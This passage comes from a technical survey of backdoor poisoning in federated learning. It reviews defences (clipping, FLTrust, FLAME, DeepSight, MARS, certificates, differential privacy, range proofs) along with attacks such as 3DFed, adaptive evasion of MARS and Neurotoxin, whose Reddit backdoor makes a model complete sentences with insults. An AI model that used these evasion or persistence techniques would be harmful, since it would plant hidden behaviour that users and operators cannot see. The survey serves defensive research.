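| Repeated, split pattern | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Repeated, rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |

Clipping stopped the scaled-up attack completely but made little difference to most of the repeated attacks, as one would expect from the formula. If an attacker doesn't multiply its updates, they may be about as long as honest ones, so a limit that leaves honest updates unchanged also leaves the malicious ones unchanged. Clipping removes only the extra influence an attacker gains by multiplying.

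Clipping made the fixed-pattern backdoor fade sooner on photographs. Its success rate stayed above 50% for 127 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 263 rounds under plain averaging. On handwriting, the backdoor lasted about 50 rounds with either method.

Lian and colleagues also found mixed results when they tested clipping and noise as defences against four malicious participants out of 100 who used the whole trigger. The backdoor succeeded on 71.5% of triggered photographs and 66.2% of triggered clothing pictures, but only 0.4% of triggered digits. A defence that works on digits may therefore do little on another task, even against the same number of attackers.

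Dao and colleagues attribute the split trigger's poor results to random selection, because the attackers with different pieces no longer take part in the same rounds. When the researchers forced them to take part together, the attack became stronger. The small network that Dao and colleagues used for handwriting may be another cause. Lian and colleagues found that small image networks often failed to learn a split trigger unless the attackers trained for longer in each round.

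The strongest attack in the benchmark, IBA, optimises its trigger against the current shared model. It succeeded on 100% of triggered photographs and 98.0% of triggered handwriting samples under clipping. But such triggers already worked on photographs up to 60% of the time before the attacker sent any poisoned updates, so a good part of that success came from the trigger rather than the attacker's share of training.

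## 2020–2026: inspecting participants' updates

Norm clipping does little against an attacker whose updates are no larger than anyone else's. A server that sees each update separately can also try to recognise the backdoored ones, and reject them or give them less weight. It must do so without knowing the trigger or seeing anyone's training data, so every detector relies on an assumption about how a backdoored update differs from an honest one. Attackers can often make that assumption false, and honest participants can also violate it when data are uneven.

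### FLTrust: comparison with a small trusted dataset

Krum and the median compare participants only with each other, so they need an honest majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, avoid this by giving the server about 100 clean training examples of its own. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It trains the current shared model on its own examples, as a participant would, and obtains its own update, $u_0$.
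2. It measures the angle between $u_0$ and each participant's update $u_i$ by their cosine similarity $c_i$, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.
3. It discards updates with a negative $c_i$ and uses $c_i$ as the weight of the others.
4. It rescales every update to the length of $u_0$ and takes the weighted average:

$$\frac{\sum_i \max(0,c_i)\,\frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i}{\sum_i \max(0,c_i)}$$

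Rescaling cancels the multiplication that model replacement depends on. In the main CIFAR-10 test, all 100 participants took part in every round, and the 20 malicious ones multiplied their updates by 100. The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images under plain averaging, 96% under the median and 2% under FLTrust. Across six datasets, it never worked on more than 3% of triggered inputs under FLTrust. In one experiment with digit images, the backdoor's success rate stayed near zero even when 95% of the participants were malicious.

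These backdoors all relied on scaled-up updates. Cao and colleagues also designed attacks against FLTrust, but only to ruin the model's accuracy, so they didn't test a backdoor adapted to the defence. The direction test may not penalise one much. If an update combines a useful change in exactly the server's direction with an equally long backdoor change at a right angle to it, its cosine similarity to the server's update is still 0.71. An honest participant with unusual data could easily score lower.

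FLTrust also needs its trusted examples to be representative. Without an attack, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 18% when those examples covered the ten classes evenly and 21% when 60% of them came from one class. When 80% came from one class, the error rate was 90%, no better than guessing. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning. That seems too strong, since Google has had employees type on Gboard to create such data, though its employees are not a representative sample of a billion keyboard users.

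### The robust learning rate: agreement of signs

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, proposed a test that needs no trusted data. For each coordinate, the server subtracts the number of updates that lower the weight from the number that raise it. If $u_{k,i}$ is participant $k$'s change to weight $i$, the server's learning rate for that weight is

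$$\eta_i=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if }\left|\sum_k \operatorname{sign}(u_{k,i})\right|\ge\theta\\[2pt] -\eta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten participants and a threshold $\theta$ (theta) of 6, if nine updates would raise a weight and one would lower it, the difference is 8 and the server applies the average as usual. If six would raise it and four would lower it, the difference is only 2, so the server moves the weight in the opposite direction to the average. The method assumes that attackers and honest participants push the weights that carry the backdoor in opposite directions. The attackers may still determine the average for those weights by sending larger changes, in which case reversing it moves the model away from the backdoor.

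When a tenth of the participants were malicious and clothing images were spread evenly across participants, the backdoor had a 100% success rate under averaging, even with clipping and noise. The sign rule reduced this to 0%, while main-task accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. On digits written by 3,383 people, about 34 of whom took part in each round, the rule also reduced the success rate to 0%, but accuracy fell from 98.5% to 95.2%. In one clothing run with a different trigger, the reported success rate under the rule is still 98.7%, but it is 0% in an almost identical run, so the 98.7% may be a misprint.

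Honest participants also disagree with each other, and the server then reverses useful changes. The problem grows with the number of attackers the defense is meant to withstand, because the threshold has to exceed the number expected in a round. When 40% of participants were malicious, accuracy on clothing images was 82.5%, compared with 92.7% under averaging. When Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch with no attackers, it reached 27.9% accuracy under the rule and 74.8% under averaging. In their test of repeated attacks on photographs, the fixed-pattern backdoor succeeded on 11.3% of triggered images in the last 30 rounds of the attack, but its success rate had peaked at 100%.

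### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

*FLAME* (2021) tries to reduce the noise needed to erase a backdoor by first removing the most harmful updates:

1. The server groups updates that point in similar directions and keeps a group containing more than half of them.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates it received.
3. It averages them and adds noise in proportion to the clipping limit.

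Clustering is meant to catch the malicious updates whose direction differs most from the others. Clipping and noise are meant to counter any malicious updates that remain.

Wan, Ning and colleagues later tested FLAME with 20 updates per round, four of them malicious. FLAME caught all four in a model replacement attack on CIFAR-10, but it also rejected five of the 16 honest updates. They also tested it against 3DFed, an attack from 2023 that makes its updates resemble honest ones and adapts according to whether the server seems to accept them. On handwritten digits, FLAME accepted all four 3DFed updates and rejected nine honest ones. In both cases it kept 11 of the 20 updates, the smallest possible majority. With 3DFed, this raised the attackers' share of the average from 20% to 36%.

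Dao and colleagues found the same problem with a much simpler attack, which used a fixed pattern on photographs and did not try to imitate honest updates. The backdoor succeeded on 84.2% of triggered images with FLAME and 58.2% without it. In rounds with attackers, about 15% of all updates were malicious, but only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME rejected were, so rejecting updates at random would have worked better. The backdoored updates were apparently more typical than many honest ones. Attacks that alter only a few layers can also pass FLAME.

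### DeepSight: what an update reveals of its training data

In 2022, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues proposed DeepSight, which examines each update for signs of the data used to produce it. They assumed that an attacker trains on less varied data than honest participants do, because many of the attacker's examples carry the target label.

Training on pictures of birds mostly changes the last-layer weights that feed the bird score, so the sizes of the changes in that layer show roughly which classes a participant's data contained. The server also looks for clues about the data by feeding random inputs to both the participant's model and the shared model and comparing their outputs. Tests of an attack in *Venomancer* (2024) used three sets of 20,000 random inputs for this. DeepSight then groups updates that seem to come from similar data, rejects a group if more than a third of its updates appear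 to come from training on a narrow range of classes, and clips the updates it keeps. Judging whole groups is meant to protect an honest participant with unusual data.

In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, DeepSight caught 93.7% of the malicious updates in the fixed-pattern attack on handwriting, and 58.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. On photographs it caught only 10.4% of the malicious updates. In both tests, the attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples. This much poisoning may stand out more among 62 classes of handwritten characters than among ten classes of photographs, where an honest participant's data can easily be just as lopsided.

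DeepSight is also slow. In tests by Wan and colleagues, it took 102 seconds to process 20 updates, compared with 2 seconds for averaging.

### AlignIns and BackdoorIndicator

In AlignIns, which Xu, Zhang and Hu published in 2025, the server measures the angle between each update and the current shared model. It also takes the largest entries of each update and counts how many have the same sign as most participants' changes to the same weight. It rejects updates that are unusual on either measure and clips the rest. Using only the largest entries for the sign check keeps millions of small, noisy changes from hiding a few important ones. But the method still depends on honest participants agreeing about those weights more than attackers do.

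BackdoorIndicator, by Li and Dai (2024), sets a trap. It relies on their observation that training a second backdoor with the same target label helps an earlier one survive. The server does this:

1. It trains the shared model to give chosen labels to images unrelated to the main task, such as traffic signs. This amounts to a harmless backdoor of its own.
2. It sends the model to the participants, whose honest training should make the model forget these labels.
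3. It tests each returned model on the unrelated images and rejects those that still remember the labels too well.

The server doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or target label. In tests by Wan and colleagues, BackdoorIndicator caught 97.5% of the malicious updates in a model-replacement attack when it used traffic signs, and rejected no honest ones. It caught 37.5% of the malicious updates from CerP and none from 3DFed. CerP, an attack from 2023, adjusts the trigger and the model together so that the weights need to change less.

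Dao and colleagues got a very different result. In rounds without attackers, BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.1% of honest updates, and the model reached only 61.3% accuracy. The two groups used different settings, and neither isolated the cause of the discrepancy. A server operator would still need to calibrate the test carefully before relying on it.

### MARS: a measure meant to reflect the backdoor itself

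In September 2025, Wan, Ning and colleagues argued in *MARS* that such failures all occur because size, distance and consistency are only loosely tied to backdoors, so an attacker can adjust them without giving up the backdoor.

They demonstrated this with 20 updates, four from 3DFed. Some malicious updates were shorter than honest ones, so a length limit would not affect them. In a two-dimensional projection, the malicious updates lay among the honest ones. Their cosine similarity to honest updates was about −0.08, which was not unusually low, since one pair of honest updates had a similarity of −0.54. The malicious updates were not unusually similar to each other either, at about −0.08, compared with 0.77 for another honest pair.

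MARS instead tries to estimate how strongly each neuron could respond to a trigger. Let $x$ be an ordinary input, $\delta(x)$ the same input with the trigger, and $F_k^{(l)}$ the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$. The neuron's "backdoor energy" is the average difference between its two outputs. The server can't calculate this without the data and the trigger, but it can bound it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\right\|\le \operatorname{Lip}\!\left(f_k^{(l)}\right)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\operatorname{Lip}\!\left(f^{(i)}\right)\,\mathbb{E}\|x-\delta(x)\|$$

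Here $f^{(i)}$ is layer $i$ by itself, and $f_k^{(l)}$ is the part of layer $l$ that computes neuron $k$. $\operatorname{Lip}$ is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a part of the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. If two earlier layers magnify differences by at most 2 and 3, and the neuron by at most 4, a trigger that changes the image by 0.5 can change the neuron's output by at most 12.

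For neurons in the same layer of one model, only the first factor differs. MARS therefore drops the others and estimates each neuron's energy from its own weights:

1. For each participant's model, the server keeps the highest 5% of values in each layer and joins them into one list.
2. It divides the lists into two groups by comparing their distributions, ignoring which neuron each value came from. Two attackers may use different neurons for the same backdoor.
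3. If the groups are nearly the same, it accepts everyone. Otherwise it accepts the group with lower values.

The simplification in MARS's estimate is open to question because the factors it drops are equal within one model but may differ between the participants' models that the server compares, since their earlier layers can differ. A high value also shows only that a neuron could magnify some difference, not that a trigger exists.

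MARS nevertheless caught every malicious update in tests on three image datasets against three attacks. It rejected honest updates in only one of the nine combinations of dataset and attack, and there it rejected 3.6% of them. Wan and colleagues used 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. Each round involved 20 participants, exactly four of them malicious. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The rates include images that already belong to the target class, so about 10% means that the backdoor has no effect.

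| Server's rule | Model replacement | CerP | 3DFed | Honest updates rejected under 3DFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% | 0% |
| FLAME | 8.7% | 10.6% | 97.5% | 55.6% |
| DeepSight | 99.9% | 74.2% | 98.9% | 6.3% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 9.3% | 71.9% | 96.7% | 53.8% |
| MARS | 9.4% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 0% |

The DeepSight row may understate how well the defence works. Dao and colleagues found a mistake in 3DFed's published code that weakened its version of DeepSight, and any comparison that reuses this code has the same problem.

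MARS also kept the 3DFed backdoor out when 95% of participants were malicious, and rejected no one when all were honest. To save time, it skips fully connected layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer before. When attackers altered only one of these layers, MARS accepted all of their updates and rejected all the honest ones, but the backdoor did not work. The backdoor's failure is limited reassurance, because Rakin and colleagues had built working last-layer backdoors in finished models by designing the trigger to fit the altered weights.

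In the hardest test, the attacker knew about MARS and trained its model to have low backdoor energy. When the attacker gave this goal little weight, MARS still caught every malicious update. When the attacker gave it more weight, the malicious models' energy fell below that of the honest ones, so MARS accepted every malicious update and rejected at least 97.5% of honest ones. The backdoor succeeded 100% of the time, and main-task accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

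Wan and colleagues fixed this by accepting the larger group instead of the one with lower energy. This variant, MARS*, caught every malicious update however much weight the attacker gave to lowering its energy, and attack success stayed below 10%. But it needs an honest majority in each round, so it can't also withstand attacks in which 95% of participants are malicious. The tests don't include an attacker who tries to match the honest participants' energy instead of minimising its own, so the published results don't show whether such an attacker would have to weaken its backdoor to succeed.

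### A theoretical limit on inspection

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. One of their constructions adds a check for a digital signature, so the model behaves normally unless the input contains a signature that only the attacker can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only query the model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the clean one. For a simpler type of model built from random features, they proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that even full access to the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor. In both cases the attacker controls all of training, so the proofs don't settle the federated case, where the attacker supplies only some of the updates and the backdoor has to survive averaging.

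### Rejecting honest participants

With uneven data, a detector tends to reject more honest updates and miss more malicious ones. When Wan and colleagues tested FLAME against 3DFed on almost evenly mixed photographs, FLAME caught every malicious update but rejected 31% of honest ones. On the three less evenly mixed versions of the data, it caught at most 2.5% of malicious updates and rejected about 56% of honest ones. MARS made no errors on any of the four versions.

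Defenses that inspect updates can harm participants even when there is no attack. In rounds with no malicious participants, Dao and colleagues found that FLAME rejected 39.3% of updates and DeepSight 25.6%. Overall accuracy was still 72.6% with FLAME and 73.7% with DeepSight, but this average over all users may not reflect the harm to those whose updates the server keeps rejecting.

At the scale of a phone keyboard, even a very accurate detector would reject mostly honest participants. In the Gboard run of 6,500 phones per round, 1,000 hijacked phones would have delivered one malicious update every five or six rounds. A detector that caught all of these but wrongly rejected 1% of honest updates would reject 65 honest phones per round, or about 350 for every malicious one. Permanently banning every flagged phone would therefore be a bad idea. Reducing the weight of suspicious updates is less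 harsh but lets more of the attack through.

### Inspection against secure aggregation

All these detectors need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The conflict is especially direct for DeepSight, which relies on what an update reveals about the participant's data.

Participants can have their updates inspected without exposing them by splitting each update into two random-looking parts and sending the parts to separate servers. Neither part reveals anything alone, but the servers can jointly calculate the distances between updates by secure two-party computation. FLAME describes a version of its defence that works in a similar way. This method takes far more computation than ordinary inspection, and it protects privacy only if the two servers don't share what they receive.

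*RoFL* (2021) adds range proofs, which Sun and colleagues had suggested, to secure aggregation, so that the server can enforce a length limit on updates it can't read. Proving the result of a more elaborate test, such as running a model on thousands of random inputs, would take much more computation.

*BaFFLe* (2020) has participants test the new shared model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it, instead of inspecting individual updates. They look for sudden changes in how often the model confuses particular classes. This works with secure aggregation because everyone receives the shared model anyway. However, a backdoor that doesn't affect how the model handles ordinary inputs may cause no such change, and rejecting the shared model discards that round's honest updates along with the attacker's.

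## 2021–2026: guarantees that limit what a minority can change

A detector that catches every published attack may still miss the next one. Since 2021, researchers have also tried to prove limits on what a minority of participants can do, without having to identify them. Most of these results are certificates, which guarantee that, under certain conditions, the attackers can't have changed the model's answer for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and the certificate covers.

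### Voting among separately trained models

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposed training many shared models, each with a different group of participants, and combining their predictions on each input by vote. A malicious participant can corrupt only the models it helped to train, however it scales or disguises its updates.

The arithmetic is easiest in a later version by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *FLCert*, which can put each participant in exactly one group. Suppose 110 participants form eleven groups of ten. Without an attack, eight of the models label a certain picture "car" and three label it "bird". A malicious participant can at worst switch its own group's vote, which makes the count 7 to 4. Two in different groups can make it 6 to 5, and three can make it 5 to 6. The certificate for this picture therefore covers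 two attackers. In general, if the leading label has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up $n_z$, then $m$ attackers can't change the result when

$$n_y-n_z>2m$$

The guarantee also covers backdoors, because a picture with a trigger is an input like any other. If the clean models mostly ignore green paint, a few attackers can't change the vote on green cars. In the FLCert experiments, certified accuracy was about the same with and without a trigger on the test inputs.

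With 1,000 participants in 500 groups, FLCert reached a certified accuracy of 81% on handwritten digits when 100 participants were malicious, and 74% when the data was also uneven. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero if even one participant is malicious, because that participant can use model replacement to turn it into any other model.

The 2021 version uses random groups that can overlap. With $n$ participants and groups of $k$, the condition is

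$$p_y-p_z>2-2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the shares of all possible groups whose models vote for the two leading labels. The fraction is the share of groups without a malicious member. With 20 attackers among 1,000 participants and groups of ten, it is 82%, so the leading label needs a lead of about 37 percentage points. Certified accuracy on digits was 88% in this case, but it fell to zero at 61 attackers.

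This sudden drop follows from the formula. With 61 attackers, 47% of groups contain at least one, so the required lead is 93.7 points. There are too many possible groups to train a model on each, so the server trains 500 models and estimates the vote shares from those. Even if all 500 agree, the lead this estimate can guarantee is slightly below the required 93.7 points. Training more models would help a little, but with groups of ten, no number of models could certify more than 66 attackers, because above that number most groups contain at least one attacker.

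Cao and colleagues proved that improving their bound requires assumptions about how the models train. Smaller groups of clients tolerate more attackers but produce less accurate models. They also weaken secure aggregation, because in a group of two, either member can recover the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

The main drawback is the computation needed after training, because every prediction requires running all the models. In the Gboard example with 1,000 hijacked phones, the top label would have to lead by more than 2,000 votes, so Google would have to run over 2,000 models to suggest one word. Voting is more practical for a small group of organisations. On a task with 30 participants, random pairs could still certify some predictions when eight were malicious.

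### Clipping and noise on the shared model

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, wanted a certificate that requires training only one model. Their method works as follows:

1. The server averages the updates as usual.
2. If the length of the new shared model exceeds a limit, the server shrinks the model to that limit. (Norm clipping shrinks each update instead.)
3. It adds random noise to every weight and sends the model out for the next round.
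4. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model, which vote on each input.

If the difference between the poisoned model and the clean one is small compared with the noise, their noisy copies are hard to tell apart. A label that wins the vote by a clear margin among one model's copies must then also win among the other's.

The certificate covers triggers up to a certain size, measured as the length of the change that the attacker makes to a training example. When $R$ of $N$ participants attack in the same way and all have equal weight in the average, the paper's formula for this size simplifies to

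$$r=\frac{N\sigma}{R\,\gamma\,\tau\,\lambda\,\beta\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2P}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise on each weight, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the two leading labels. The attackers multiply their updates by $\gamma$, take $\tau$ training steps at learning rate $\lambda$, and poison a share $\beta$ of their examples. $L$ measures how much a change in the data affects training, and $P$ is a product of factors, each at most 1, for the rounds after the attack. Doubling the number of attackers or $\gamma$ halves the size of the largest trigger that the certificate covers.

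In the default digit experiment, one of 20 participants poisoned 5% of its examples and multiplied its update by ten. If the vote shares are 70% and 10%, the formula gives a size of about 1.3. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, that covers turning one pixel from black to white, but not two. The trigger in the experiment had a size of only 0.1.

In theory, honest rounds after the attack shrink $P$, so the certificate eventually covers triggers of any size. In the experiments, however, extra rounds didn't increase the largest size covered. The paper attributes this to limited numerical precision, but the default settings seem to be a more basic cause. They set the limit on the model's length to at least 200 times the noise on each weight, which puts every factor in $P$ so close to 1 that no realistic number of rounds would make a difference.

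The proof also assumes that all attackers act in the same round and that the model's error is a convex function of its weights, which is not true of deep networks. The experiments used single-layer classifiers with at most about 37,000 weights. Adding noise let the certificate cover larger triggers but lowered accuracy.

Cao and colleagues object that CRFL certifies nothing against even one unrestricted attacker, because a malicious participant can change its data as much as it likes. This is a gap in the guarantee rather than a demonstrated attack, but Fang and Chen found that it matters in practice. Adding enough noise for the certificate to cover the whole trigger stopped their own attack but greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

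In *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended this approach and proved that their version can cover larger triggers. Before clipping and adding noise, the server gives less weight to participants whose past updates resemble each other. The improvement therefore depends partly on attackers behaving alike, the kind of assumption detectors make.

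### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits how much any one participant can affect the outcome of training, whether that participant is honest or not. Let $D$ and $D'$ be the data of two groups of participants that differ in one member, and let $E$ be any set of possible final models. Training satisfies participant-level $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if

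$$\Pr[\text{model from }D'\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{model from }D\in E]+\delta$$

$E$ could be the set of all models that contain a certain backdoor. If $\varepsilon=0.63$ and we ignore the small term $\delta$, one attacker can make such a model at most 1.9 times as likely as it would otherwise be. For four attackers the factor is $e^{4\varepsilon}$, or about 12, so the protection weakens quickly as the number of attackers grows.

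Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this into a certificate. If the model's average confidence is $F_A$ in its leading label and $F_B$ in the next, the label is safe against any number of attackers below

$$K=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

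They tested this with 200 participants on the easy task of telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, with $\varepsilon=0.63$ and $\delta=0.0029$. If the model is 90% confident in one digit and 10% in the other, $K$ is 1.7, so the certificate covers one attacker. Even if the model is completely certain, $K$ is only 4.5. They certified some predictions against about four attackers, close to this limit, with a main-task accuracy of 97%.

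The confidences are averages over 1,000 separately trained models, so this certificate also requires a lot of computation. Using all of them consumes 1,000 times as much of the privacy allowance $\varepsilon$ as using one.

More privacy doesn't always give a better certificate. A smaller $\varepsilon$ limits each attacker more tightly, but the extra noise makes the model less confident, which brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer together. Xie and colleagues found that an intermediate $\varepsilon$ worked best and that its value depended on the task. Uneven data reduced the number of attackers they could certify against, because it made the model less accurate.

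Naseri and colleagues measured what this kind of privacy does to actual attacks, with one attacker in every round:

| Task | ε | Attack success | Main-task accuracy | Accuracy under attack, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8 | 38% | 83% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 6% | 78% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 48% | 82% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.8 | 8% | 78% | 84% |
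| Mood of tweets | 2.2 | 15% | 55% | 80% |
| Next word on Reddit | 1.2 | 39–50% | 16% | about 20% |

The stricter setting nearly eliminated the backdoor on photographs but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. It also left the model little better than chance at classifying tweets into two sentiment categories.

These results are much stronger than the certificate guarantees. At $\varepsilon=3$, the formula covers a single attacker only if the model is about 400 times as confident in its top label as in the next one. Most of the protection in the table is therefore not guaranteed to hold against a cleverer attacker.

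Differential privacy reduces accuracy because it needs so much noise. The server adds noise to the sum of the clipped updates, and the noise on every weight must be proportional to the clipping limit $M$ because a participant could change any single weight by that much. If the noise on each weight has a typical size of $M$, the noise across a model with 11 million weights has a total length of about 3,300$M$. Twenty honest updates add up to at most 20$M$, while 6,500 can add up to 6,500$M$. Differential privacy therefore suits a keyboard model trained on thousands of phones per round better than a model trained by a group of hospitals.

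Protection against backdoors also depends heavily on who adds the noise. In some systems, participants add it themselves during training to protect individual examples from the server. Malicious participants can skip this step, and Naseri and colleagues found that the backdoor then worked better than when nobody added noise.

In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that such noise can also interfere with detection. Attackers who added the noise were hard to detect but had weaker backdoors, and those who skipped it stood out from honest participants. Colluding attackers could avoid this trade-off by choosing disturbances that hid each of their updates but cancelled out in the sum. Their average success rate against six defences was 90.3%. This doesn't contradict the participant-level certificate, which assumes that the server itself clips the updates and adds the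 noise.

### Proving the size of a hidden update

Range proofs let the server enforce a size limit under secure aggregation. They are zero-knowledge proofs, so they reveal nothing about a hidden number except that it lies within the limit. In the earlier example with Ann, Bob and Cem, a limit of 10 would still let Cem enter 10 instead of 9, but Cem could not produce a valid proof for 60.

In *RoFL*, each participant makes a cryptographic commitment to every entry of its update, which hides the value but prevents the participant from changing it later. The participant then proves that the committed values respect a limit on either the Euclidean norm of the whole update or the size of each entry. The server checks the proofs and combines the commitments.

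For a model with 262,000 weights, each participant sends 75 MB to prove that its update is within a limit on total length, or 51 MB to prove that each coordinate is within a limit. The update alone would take about 1 MB. If the traffic grew in proportion to the model, the length proof for a keyboard model with 10 million weights would require each phone to send nearly 3 GB per round.

*RoFL* can save work by checking only a random sample of the weights. This assumes that a successful attack must exceed the limit on at least 0.5% of the model's weights, in which case a sample of about 3,700 is almost certain to include a violation. The sample would usually miss an attack that exceeds the limit on a single weight, so sampling is least reliable against attackers who change very little of the model.

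Proofs of total length must also rule out wraparound in the arithmetic these systems use. If numbers wrap at 100, an update whose only nonzero coordinate is 10 has a squared length of 100, which wraps to 0 and would pass any limit. One way to prevent this is to limit each coordinate as well.

Newer systems mainly reduce overhead or remove assumptions. *PINE* (2023) proves a limit on an update's total length when participants split their updates among several servers. *Armadillo* (2025) needs only one server and can prove limits of both kinds. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) also supports both, and avoids a separate range proof for each coordinate. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), proof size grows only logarithmically with the number of weights, although participants must still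 send the hidden update itself.

### A limit on total length or on each weight

*PINE* limits the total length of each update, citing evidence that such a limit stops many realistic attacks. However, like a distance test, this limit lets an attacker concentrate all of the permitted change in a few weights, which a limit on the change to each weight would prevent.

Suppose an honest update typically changes each of 11 million weights by 1 unit, so its length is about 3,300. The server could limit updates to that length, or it could limit the change to any one weight to 10 units, since honest changes vary.

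| Limit | Largest change to one weight | Greatest total length |
|---|---|---|
| Total length only | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Each coordinate only | 10 | 33,000 |
| Both | 10 | 3,300 |

On its own, the limit on each coordinate lets an attacker who changes every weight send an update ten times as long as an honest one. When the update's length is also limited, an attacker who uses the full length allowed must spread the change over at least 110,000 weights.

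Averaging reduces these figures but not their ratio. Over the 3,000 rounds of the Gboard run, 1,000 hijacked phones could push the model by about 0.08 times the length limit. If the model had 11 million weights, they could concentrate this push on one weight and move it by about 280 units. With a limit of 10 on each coordinate, they could move it by less than 1 unit.

A limit on each coordinate isn't enough if it is too high. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* lets each coordinate be as large as the norm of the whole update, so an attacker can still concentrate its change in one weight. The limit seems meant to prevent wraparound.

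Even a tight limit on each coordinate doesn't rule out backdoors. The attack by Baruch and colleagues in 2019 made small changes to every weight, which might well stay within such a limit. A server could also restrict which weights participants may change, but honest participants need some freedom to change weights during training.

### How far the guarantees reach

Researchers are still developing certificates. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) builds on the same family of measures that CRFL used to compare probability distributions. But the federated experiments described here used models far smaller than current language models. The FLCert tests used an image network with about 270,000 weights and a two-layer model for next-word prediction. The tests of privacy certificates used small image networks and a two-layer text classifier.

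The voting theorem applies to models of any size because it depends only on the vote counts. But for a language model with a billion weights, using 500 groups would require storing 500 billion weights and running all 500 models for every prediction. The certificate would also cover only one predicted word at a time, so a long answer would need a large enough majority for every word.

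## 2021–2026: weights that honest participants rarely change

An attacker rarely takes part in every round of a long training run, so its backdoor has to survive further training by honest participants after the attacker's last update. The 2018 backdoors in next-word prediction models lasted because honest participants rarely changed the weights for rare words. Attackers have since looked for such weights deliberately, and several defences restrict which weights participants can influence.

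### Why backdoors fade

Suppose an attacker raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.70, and the backdoor works only while the weight is above 0.60. The main task works best with the weight at 0.50, so honest training moves the weight back toward that value. The backdoor stops working after 14 rounds if each round closes 5% of the remaining gap, and after 139 rounds if each round closes 0.5%. If honest participants never change the weight, the backdoor stays.

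Honest training changes some weights far more than others. In a model with 100 weights, for example, an honest update might change one weight by 10 and each of the others by 0.5. The squared length of the update would be about 125, and the one large change would account for 100 of that. Real updates also have most of their length in a small share of the weights. An attacker who leaves those weights alone can still use most of the model while avoiding the largest changes from honest training.

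### Neurotoxin

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) based an attack on this observation. The attacker checks which weights of the shared model changed most in the previous round and assumes that honest participants will mostly change the same ones in the next. It then trains on its poisoned data as usual but does not change those weights, so that the backdoor relies on weights that honest participants rarely change. Wang and colleagues had applied a similar idea to inputs, looking for ones that honest participants rarely have.

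If the attacker avoids too many weights, the backdoor becomes hard to learn. In the Reddit tests, avoiding a small share of the weights made the backdoor last longer than an ordinary one, but avoiding a large share made it fade sooner.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on ten tasks: two in next-word prediction, two in sentiment analysis and six in image recognition. The server picked ten participants per round and always used norm clipping, with the strictest limit that didn't harm ordinary training. The attacker controlled one of the ten for a limited number of rounds and then left, supplying about 0.2% to 1% of all updates in the run.

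They measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds it keeps working after the attacker leaves:

$$l=\max\{t:\ \alpha(G^t,\hat D)>\kappa\}$$

Here $t$ is the number of rounds since the attacker left, $\alpha(G^t,\hat D)$ is the attack success rate of the shared model $G^t$ on the triggered inputs $\hat D$, and $\kappa$ is a threshold, usually 50%.

In the Reddit experiment, the attacker wanted the model to complete certain sentences with insults. The table gives the backdoor's lifespan in rounds, first for an ordinary attack and then for Neurotoxin. The columns differ in how many rounds the attacker took part in.

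| Subject of the sentences | 40 rounds | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People from certain places | 11 → 67 | 18 → 110 | 44 → 197 | 55 → 235 |
| People of certain skin colours | 17 → 70 | 25 → 105 | 78 → 123 | 108 → 173 |
| Roads in certain places | 18 → 54 | 63 → 147 | 124 → 235 | 159 → 173 |

Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted longer in every case, but attacking for more rounds also helped a lot. For the sentences about roads, the backdoor from an ordinary 100-round attack outlasted the one from a 40-round Neurotoxin attack by more than 100 rounds, and using Neurotoxin in the 100-round attack added little.

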